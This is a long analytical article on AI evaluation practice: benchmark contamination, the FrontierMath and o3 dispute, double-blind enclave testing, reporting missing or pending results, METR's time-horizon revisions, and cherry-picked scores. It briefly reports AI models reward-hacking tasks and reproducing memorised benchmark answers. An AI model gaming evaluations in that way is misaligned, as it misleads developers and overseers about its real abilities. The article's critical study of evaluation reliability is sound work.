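In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, looked for contamination on GSM8K, a popular public set of school mathematics problems. They had people write more than 1,000 new problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k, without help from language models. Some models scored clearly lower on the new problems, by up to 13 points in the first version of the paper and up to 8 in a later version. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old set.

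The most advanced models showed little or no drop, so testing on fresh data can also support a developer's score. In a follow-up, GSM-Symbolic, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made new versions of GSM8K problems by changing the names and numbers. Scores varied between versions and generally fell when the numbers changed. Renewing a leaked test this way takes little work, but it is a weaker check than writing new problems because a model may have learned the pattern of the originals.

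Hospitals had faced a similar problem with a proprietary system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells medical records software, made the system, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the system gives a higher risk to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team got 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64). At the alert threshold they examined, the system missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

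Epic objected that the team had not tuned the system for its hospital, as customers are supposed to do. The researchers also used a different definition of sepsis, so some of the gap may come from the labels. In 2022, Epic overhauled the system and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data first. The same year, a randomised trial in an Ohio emergency department found that patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when staff saw the original system's alerts, and 3.0 hours when they didn't. A system with poor accuracy may still help if its alerts lead staff to check on the right patients.

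A second Michigan study, from 2024, showed how much the score depends on which predictions are counted. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers used predictions from the entire hospital stay, but 0.62 when they used only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on a suspected infection, the result was close to chance. The system had used signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so its high score was weak evidence that it could warn them. An evaluator who defines the system's use before choosing the test data would exclude those later predictions.

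### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath from new, unpublished problems to prevent contamination. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25% (Fortune, 2025). Other models scored less than 2% at the time. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen said o3 achieved this score with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it could do a great deal of reasoning on each problem.

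The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had the solutions to all but 50. Epoch had needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material for training. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept to this agreement. The Decoder quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model".

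Epoch planned to use the remaining 50 problems as a *holdout set*, for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions protects against memorised answers, though a company with the questions could still pay mathematicians to solve them. With only 50 problems, a score of 25% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the holdout could expose a large exaggeration but not a modest one.

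On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own results for the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) contrasts this with OpenAI's claim of 25%. If the two runs had used random samples of similar problems, the 15-point gap would be about four standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the runs also differed in several other ways.

| | OpenAI's run | Epoch's run |
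|---|---|---|
| Problems | 180, from the November 2024 version | 290, from the February 2025 version |
| Harness | OpenAI's own, possibly more powerful | Epoch's |
| Budget | "Aggressive" reasoning settings | 100,000 tokens per problem |
| Model | The version shown in December 2024 | The version released in April 2025 |

The budget in Epoch's column comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which lists the same limit for Epoch's runs in March, April and July 2025. Candid.Technology reports that OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, but they all changed together, so readers cannot tell from the two figures how much each one mattered. BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI's December results had included a lower-bound score, so the company had not hidden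 that o3 did worse in some conditions.

Epoch's run was independent, but most of its problems were not held out from OpenAI, which had the solutions to at least 240 of the 290. If o3 had memorised those solutions, it would probably have scored far above 10%. The low score is therefore some evidence that OpenAI kept its promise, even though it made the December announcement look too optimistic for the product customers got.

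In November 2025, Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out, then reran a selection of recent models. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the ranking stayed broadly similar.

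Epoch has also run at least one test with tighter secrecy. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Epoch tested a mathematical research system on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers agreed not to look at the problems or the system's work during the test. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record at the time. With so few problems, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. An update the following month changed or removed 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems.

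### NIST's tests on unreleased data

NIST (2026) published a road map on 24 July for its new programme of blind tests, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can volunteer their models. NIST keeps the data, runs the models and scores them all the same way.

The first three tests use images and text, and NIST's *AITE Overview* gives their size and scoring rule.

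| Task | Trials | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading measurements from quantum dots, tiny devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking images of variations in human DNA | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

A *detection cost function* usually gives separate weights to missed events and false alarms. In an emergency control room, one missed fire may matter more than many false alarms, but a simple percentage would count each error equally. NIST set these scoring rules in published test plans before inviting submissions of outside models.

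The programme's public table will include measures of uncertainty. The programme also offers some protection against selective publication, because NIST says it posts the results of every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away. The programme is also very new, and it launched with results from one model, identified in the overview only as "Example Model 1". NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. In the first of four phases, NIST will accept only a few more tests and models.

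Both sides have to trust NIST with the data and the submitted models. NIST's *FAQs* say that it protects both as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. The *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar results on other data and tasks. In AI 800-3's terms, a good score on 10,000 DNA images supports a claim about similar images but not about medicine in general.

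### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

An outside evaluator usually tests a commercial model by sending prompts to its developer's servers, where the developer can read them. The developer could instead hand over the *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training, but these are expensive to produce and easy to copy. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test in which two outside organisations evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights and without Google seeing their prompts.

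The pilot used *confidential computing*, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. The protected area is called a *secure enclave*. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure, which works roughly like this:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts it with software that both sides have agreed on.
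2. The enclave produces a signed hash of the software it is running. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip, and each party compares the hash with the one it expects. This check is called *attestation*.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends in the prompts and the test code, all through encrypted connections.
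4. Each party reviews the other's code. A party may black out confidential parts if a program confirms that they use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
5. When both parties approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever the parties chose and shuts down.

Staff from AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff judged the answers themselves. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts on harmful content in a local context. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation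 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined, the non-profit that develops the software that coordinated the tests, describes the 2026 pilot as the first to protect assets that both sides wanted to keep secret.

The published accounts give no scores for Gemini, so the pilot provides evidence about confidentiality but not about the model's safety. Everyone who wrote the technical report also belongs to an organisation that took part, but they are open about its weaknesses, some of which are serious.

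Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that the team could not replace within the project, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Trask and colleagues explain that unknown code in an enclave might copy a user's data out of it, which is the risk that step 4 is meant to remove.

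An enclave's protection also depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not working together to break it. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators therefore had to trust a company that might gain from seeing their prompts. The enclave still protected the prompts better than sending them to Google in plain text would have, but a test on another company's cloud would have been more convincing. The security firm CENSUS examined the same type of Google Cloud machine and found that the basic isolation and attestation worked as intended, but it also found weaknesses.

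The method will be harder to use with the largest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many machines, which would have to be linked by encrypted connections. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, so they regard legal agreements and code review as the main burden. The procedure also does not establish that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers will use. The o3 case suggests that this matters, because OpenAI released a different model from the one it had announced.

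### Leaks, hidden errors and small samples

Few evaluators can use an enclave today, so most tests of commercial models still expose the prompts to the developer. Contracts can forbid the developer to store the prompts or train on them, but Trask and colleagues argue that accidents could still happen. They cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Evaluators can avoid the problem with open-weight models by downloading and running them. Epoch used another company's servers to run the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath "for data security", but the servers failed so often that Epoch tested the model on only 100 problems from the main set. With 100 problems instead of 290, the standard error is about 1.7 times as large.

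An evaluator who has to use a developer's servers can stop using the cases after one test, or divide them into batches and use one batch per test. The insurance company can easily replace used cases, because new emails arrive every day and it only has to pay people to label them. A benchmark of research mathematics is much harder to replace.

Keeping a test secret also hides its mistakes. Experts wrote and reviewed FrontierMath's problems, yet errors affecting two-fifths of them remained until 2026. On a public benchmark, outsiders can find such errors, as Buchanan and colleagues did with Terminal-Bench. Private sets need a substitute for this outside checking, such as a second team that checks the labels under a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators can also publish a few examples, as Epoch AI did with 12 FrontierMath problems and logs of models' attempts at them. Readers can use these to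 judge the style of the questions and the harness, but not the accuracy of the other 326 problems.

Models' answers can help find wrong labels. If several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the official one, someone should recheck that case. In January 2026, Epoch corrected a public problem after several models had correctly answered the question as written. Reviewers should also check some cases where the models matched the official answer. Otherwise they will find only errors that made scores too low, and the corrections will raise every score.

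Some evaluators prefer to make everything public. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is building a public benchmark that asks AI models the same questions every day, and promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish the results in full. Anyone will be able to challenge its judgements, but developers will also be able to prepare for questions they know are coming. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski, 2026) avoids memorised answers by using 68 mathematics problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. This works only in fields where someone can verify a previously unknown answer, and each problem is protected only until a solution is published.

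Small private test sets also give noisy results, and a better scoring rule cannot fix that. MLCommons warns of considerable variance in its AILuminate results, both from the choice of prompts and from automatic scoring. Using human judges, as in the double-blind pilot, removes only the variance from automatic scoring. A test with just 50 cases can catch a system that fails badly but cannot rank two good ones, because the 95% interval around a score of 81% is about ±11 points, and a true accuracy of 92% would be only just outside it.

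An independent evaluator may also depend on the developer for money. xAI gave Epoch AI free computing credits and paid it to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath. Epoch disclosed this and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes results regardless of performance. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, where 8 of its 48 attempts ran into connection errors. Publishing such a poor score for a paying client supports Epoch's claim of independence. Epoch also published the number of errors, so readers can work out that Grok 4 would have scored only about 19% even if it had solved all eight of those problems.

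## Saying what has not been measured, and updating the report

Epoch AI reported how many answers were missing from its Grok 4 test, but most comparison tables mark a missing score with only a dash. The dash can stand for at least seven situations. The table below gives sentences that Northgate, the fictional testing company from the earlier example, could use in its report on Heron 2.

| State | What a reader may infer | Sentence for the report |
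|---|---|---|
| Not planned | Nothing about performance, and no result will follow | "We do not plan to test Heron 2 on video, because it accepts only text." |
| Pending | Nothing about performance yet, but a result should follow | "We will start the cyberattack tests on 9 November, when the test network is ready." |
| Under way | The tester may already know roughly how the model is doing | "We have finished 140 of 400 attempts and will publish the score when all 400 are complete." |
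| Run but invalid | The measurement failed, which is different from a low score | "We discarded the long-document run of 12 October because a server fault cut off a third of the documents." |
| Beyond the test's range | The model's ability is above the highest level the test can measure, or below the lowest | "Heron 2 solved all 60 tasks, so this test gives only a lower bound." |
| Measured on an earlier version | Roughly how the released model may perform, if little changed | "The score of 58% belongs to the August preview. We have not tested the released version." |
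| Finished but withheld | Someone knows the result, and it may be unfavourable | "We have finished the biology tests but are withholding the scores because they would help an attacker." |

Explaining why results are missing lets readers judge the omission. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". Readers may disagree with that reason, but they know not to expect a report.

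Published lists often don't distinguish between these states. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon on its results page, whose latest logged update is from 8 May 2026. It explained that it has limited capacity, skips some releases and may take a long time to finish a measurement. Any of these reasons could apply to any of the models, so readers could not tell whether a result for GPT-5.5 was weeks away or would never come. METR was clearer about a model it tested before release, which it listed as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)".

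A score can look ordinary even when a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but few of its tasks were long enough to challenge the model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

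A test may also stop distinguishing between stronger and weaker models at scores far below 100%. In OpenAI's report on o3, that model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that OpenAI had used an easier form of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creator, SecureBio, required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The tie may therefore have come from the limits of the easier form.

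A run can be invalid even if all the software works. In a follow-up to its randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, METR (2026) found that some developers had refused to take part, or had withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Many developers were also running agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task was hard to interpret. METR called the method unreliable but said the true speed-up was probably larger than the data suggested. The missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI would have helped most. A note on an invalid run is much more useful when it gives the likely direction of the error.

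### Writing a pending entry

Readers should be able to check later whether the publisher kept to a pending entry. Northgate could write:

> Northgate has no result yet for harmful medical advice. The physicians who will judge the answers start work on 2 November. Northgate's head of safety testing is responsible for the run and will publish the result by 27 November, whatever it is. Until then, Northgate makes no claim that Heron 2 is safe for patients to use.

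The entry specifies the axis because any test could fulfill a promise of "further safety tests". It also gives the reason for the delay and someone to ask about it. The date lets readers see when the test is overdue. If Northgate misses it, it should add a new date and an explanation but leave the old date visible. Otherwise, it could postpone the test forever without anyone noticing. Readers can see from the last sentence which conclusion has to wait. Without the promise to publish whatever the result, Northgate could hide a bad score by leaving the entry marked as pending.

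Real entries tend to have some of these parts and lack others. HOL's *Quarterly live benchmark*, a page from a software vendor, states that HOL has not yet published a scored dataset. The page identifies what is blocking the work and lists what HOL must publish with any result, including misses and limitations. It also forbids relabelling old test data, or the count of 158 test scenarios, as a result. HOL published these conditions before it had a favourable run, which makes them harder to relax later. But the entry has no date or named owner, so HOL can skip a quarter without missing a stated deadline, even though it calls the benchmark quarterly. HOL also keeps the page out of search engines until it meets the conditions, so few potential customers will find the notice.

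GetWidget's *RAG retrieval benchmark, 2026-Q2* (2026) gives June 2026 as the target date for results. The benchmark tests systems that search a set of documents before answering a question. GetWidget fixed six metrics in advance, including the cost per thousand queries, and described the 1,840 documents and 240 queries. It did not promise to publish an unfavourable result.

The plan also listed the models, so outsiders could object before the run. GetWidget chose a recent model from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7, but older models from OpenAI and Google, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR had already published results for the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. A win for Claude would partly reflect this choice of models.

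Of the three, METR makes the strongest promise to publish. Its policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. The second condition leaves room for judgement, which METR needs because it has to discard runs spoiled by reward hacking or broken software.

### Averages with a missing score

Missing scores mislead readers more when a publisher combines several scores into one. Suppose an index averages five axes, each scored from 0 to 100. Model A scores 80, 78, 76 and 74 on four of them and has no result on the fifth. If the index averages whatever scores exist, A gets 308 / 4 = 77. Model B has the same four scores and 42 on the fifth axis, so it gets 350 / 5 = 70.

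B appears seven points worse, although the two models tie on every axis where both have a score. B's developer could close the gap by withdrawing the fifth result.

Averaging A's four scores amounts to assuming that it would get 77 on the fifth axis. If its unknown score is x, its five-axis mean is

(308 + x) / 5

which lies between 61.6, if x is 0, and 81.6, if x is 100. A beats B only if x is above 42.

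The index could leave A unranked. This avoids a false comparison and removes the reward for skipping a test, because a developer that wants a rank has to complete all five. But readers lose the summary of A's four good results, and a small developer may lack the money for the fifth test. The index can reduce these drawbacks by also publishing a four-axis table, in which A and B tie at 77.

Showing the bounds keeps A in the table without inventing a score. The range from 61.6 to 81.6 includes B's 70, so readers can see that A could rank above or below B. The range's width is 100 points times the weight of the missing axis, so it is 20 points here and would be 40 if A lacked two results. With many missing results, the ranges become too wide to be useful. Evidence about the fifth axis can narrow A's range. If every comparable model had scored between 35 and 60 on that axis, A's mean would probably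 lie between 68.6 and 73.6.

The third option is to estimate the missing score from the other four. Suppose a formula fitted to earlier models predicts 45 for A, with a standard error of 8 points. A's mean is then 70.6, with a standard error of 8 / 5 = 1.6 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, A has about a 65% chance of being ahead of B. That is more informative than the bounds, but it assumes that A's score is missing for reasons unrelated to how well A would do. If A's developer skipped the test because an early trial went badly, the estimate is too high, and readers couldn't tell from the four published scores. METR's developer study failed for a similar reason, since the missing tasks differed from the rest.

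When a model is missing a score, bounds on its average are the safest default for a public index. An estimate can help researchers who study trends, if it is labeled as one. When the missing score is from a safety test, even a narrow range for the average is a poor substitute for the result, because strong coding scores cannot make up for a dangerous failure.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone without publishing any safety test results. It did publish performance claims, including that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought the missing report broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google explained on 3 April that it considered the model an "experimental" release.

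Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch. A spokesperson told Fortune that a fuller safety report would appear "once per model family". In May, Google said the report would come with the final version of the model family. Neither statement included a date. The full report came out on 27 June, 94 days after the public first got access to the model.

The promised document arrived, but it still lacked a comparison readers needed. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with older Gemini models on tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Although one of these comparisons favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test, reaching expert level is still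 more worrying than beating an older Gemini model.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments and complaining that Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the institute and other outsiders had tested the model. Nolan quotes the company as saying that such checks are part of developing its models. The blank in Google's report could mean either that the tests were complete by March but the results were withheld, or that some tests were still running. Google could have told readers at launch, in one sentence, whether they were waiting for a test or only for a document.

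### Revising METR's time horizons

Publishers also have to update results they have already released. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published on 29 January, replaced the estimates METR had been publishing since March 2025. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Many of the changed or removed tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy to reward-hack. METR also moved the tests from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect.

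METR listed old and new estimates in one table, and some of them changed a great deal.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (the version labelled 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Someone who compared GPT-5's new estimate with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's old one would conclude that GPT-5, the older model, was better. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. It said that some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed large changes to the harness, and some were too weak at release to affect the trend. METR did not give a reason for each model, but its change log shows that it added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 3 February, five days after the revision.

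Because the tasks and the software had both changed, METR ran extra tests to separate their effects. With the old tasks, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. With the new tasks, it was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. METR attributed a relatively small share of the changes to the software, and most of the rest to the tasks and random variation between runs. A publisher that changes two parts of a test at once can do the same by running a few models with each combination of the old and new versions.

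METR also had gaps in its long-term trend, because it had not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It filled them with the models' old estimates and marked those points in a different colour. This hybrid trend had the same doubling time as the old one, 196 days, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both trends share the same three earliest points. For models released since 2023, where METR did not need old estimates to fill gaps, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, a change that the hybrid figure does not show.

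On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve behind each time horizon. The procedure should have looked for the curve that best matched the results. Instead, it had maximised

10 × (fit to the results) − β²

where β is the steepness of the curve. The second term penalised steep curves, so every fitted curve was slightly too flat. A strong model fails mostly on the longest tasks, and a flatter curve falls to a 50% chance of success at a longer task length. The mistake therefore made strong models look better. It tended to make weak models look worse, so it also exaggerated progress. The correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.

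Other reasonable choices in the analysis would have changed the results more than correcting the mistake did. METR (2026) tested several on Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out the public tasks cut its time horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on five public research tasks. Other curve shapes lowered recent estimates by up to 35%. These changes were consistent with the wide confidence intervals, and METR considered the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Correcting the mistake was still important because it had pushed all the strongest models' results in the same direction.

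METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can look for further problems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how METR estimates the time a person needs for each task. METR averages the successful human attempts and leaves out the failures, so the human results also have missing data. Including the failures raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks then appeared harder for people than METR had assumed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend therefore looks more reliable than any one model's estimate, but ErnestScribbler varied the human times and kept the tasks the same, and METR's own revision shows that new tasks can also change the trend.

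In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and questioned the time-horizon scale. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AIs, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots beside the time horizons, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks.

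In January METR promised to develop tests for stronger models, and it published an update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Re-running the original tasks, which a program could mark automatically, would not have revealed this weakness.

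### Withdrawing a benchmark

METR could repair its tasks and recalculate its scores. OpenAI decided to abandon SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created in 2024 by selecting 500 software problems from an older set. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the problem description, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

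If all 82 problems were impossible, the highest score a model could get without having seen the answers would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, barely above the record. The true limit is uncertain, because some of the 82 may be only very difficult, and the audit did not cover 362 of the 500 problems. A model that had seen the answer could still pass a faulty problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes.

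OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a second AI judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, asked other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement.

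OpenAI later retracted this recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, in which an AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty. The best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, but no model could have scored much above 70% if every faulty task had been unsolvable. Models must therefore have been passing many of the faulty tasks, possibly because some of the tests were too weak and accepted incomplete repairs.

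A developer that abandons a benchmark ends a public comparison with its rivals, so it has an interest in which benchmarks it drops. OpenAI supported both decisions with audits and named several of the faulty SWE-bench Verified problems so that outsiders could examine them. It also admitted that its replacement was flawed. If a developer simply left a benchmark out of its next model report, readers would have no way to check its reasons.

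After a benchmark is withdrawn, its old scores should stay in the record, but with a warning. Reuel and colleagues include a field in *Evaluation Cards* that marks a benchmark as active, deprecated or superseded. Their software cannot fill in this field automatically and shows nothing unless someone fills it in by hand, so a reader could easily mistake an abandoned benchmark for an active one.

If an index's publisher removed the fifth axis in the earlier example because it was faulty, Model B's average would rise from 70 to 77 although the model had not changed. The publisher should recalculate every model's score, give the index a new version number and keep the old table available. Otherwise, B's developer could advertise the change as a seven-point improvement in the model.

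### Do pending lists excuse early release?

A company could use a neat list of unfinished tests to make a premature release look responsible. Google's "experimental" label worked similarly, giving the public a reason for the missing report without limiting who could use the model.

The objection matters most for tests of dangerous abilities. If a company has not finished measuring a model's speed or cost, customers can wait for the figures or run their own tests. But if it has not finished testing whether the model helps people make biological weapons, a result that arrives three months after release comes too late to prevent misuse during those months. The company needs that result to claim the model is safe to release, so it should delay the release until the test is finished.

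Meta partly followed this principle when it held back Muse Spark 1.3's "max reasoning" setting for safety testing. But it advertised that setting's scores, so it benefited from the model's performance before the safety results were ready.

Requiring every test to be complete before release would cause other problems. Thorough evaluations such as METR's can take weeks, and many independent testers get access to a model only when the public does. Reed and colleagues note that testing before release is sometimes done under severe time pressure, and a rule covering every test could make this worse. A more practical rule would list in advance the few results the release depends on and allow the others to follow by a fixed date.

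A company is also harder to hold to account when it doesn't list its pending tests. If Google had stated at launch which tests were unfinished, critics could have asked why it was releasing the model before finishing them. Instead, they spent months trying to find out whether the tests had taken place.

The British lawmakers asked Google to publish safety reports on a set timeline and to define deployment as when the public gets access. That definition would have made the "experimental" label irrelevant. But unless the timeline required the report before the release, a company could meet both demands and still release a model weeks before finishing the most important tests.

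## Choosing which results to publish

Developers run far more tests than they report. They try many versions of a model during training, and nobody expects them to publish every score. But this freedom lets them mislead readers with accurate numbers, by publishing only the best of many runs or omitting tests that went badly.

### The best of many runs

Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, tests each on 500 tasks and publishes the highest score. The versions are equally good and would solve 70% of such tasks in the long run. The standard error of one score is

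√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

or about 2 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the 27 scores will on average be 2.0 standard errors too high. The developer can therefore expect to announce about 74% for a 70% model.

| Versions tested | Expected error of the best score, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 |
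| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 |

The first few extra versions inflate the score the most. Testing ten versions instead of one adds 3.2 points, while going from ten to a hundred adds only about 2 more.

If every version attempts the same 500 tasks, the errors are not fully independent. An easy set of tasks raises all 27 scores together, so choosing the highest score inflates the result only through variation between runs. On SWE-bench Verified, where repeated runs had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points, the best of 27 scores would still be at least 3 points too high.

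Real versions also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. If σ is the standard deviation of the errors and τ that of the versions' true abilities, the best of 27 will score about

2.0 × √(σ² + τ²)

above the average version, and the genuine share of that lead is τ² / (σ² + τ²). With σ and τ both at 2 points, the winner appears 5.7 points better than average but is really only 2.8 points better. The developer can remove the exaggeration by testing the winner once more on new tasks and publishing the second score.

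### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings R:

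P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model that leads by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested several unreleased models on the site under false names and could then withhold the results. To identify who owned these models, they collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so the counts may be slightly wrong.

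Singh and colleagues disclose that many of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena had its own reputation to protect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* did not dispute that it had tested 27 variants for Meta, but denied that it had favoured large companies. LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that few providers knew about the option, given how little the smaller ones used it.

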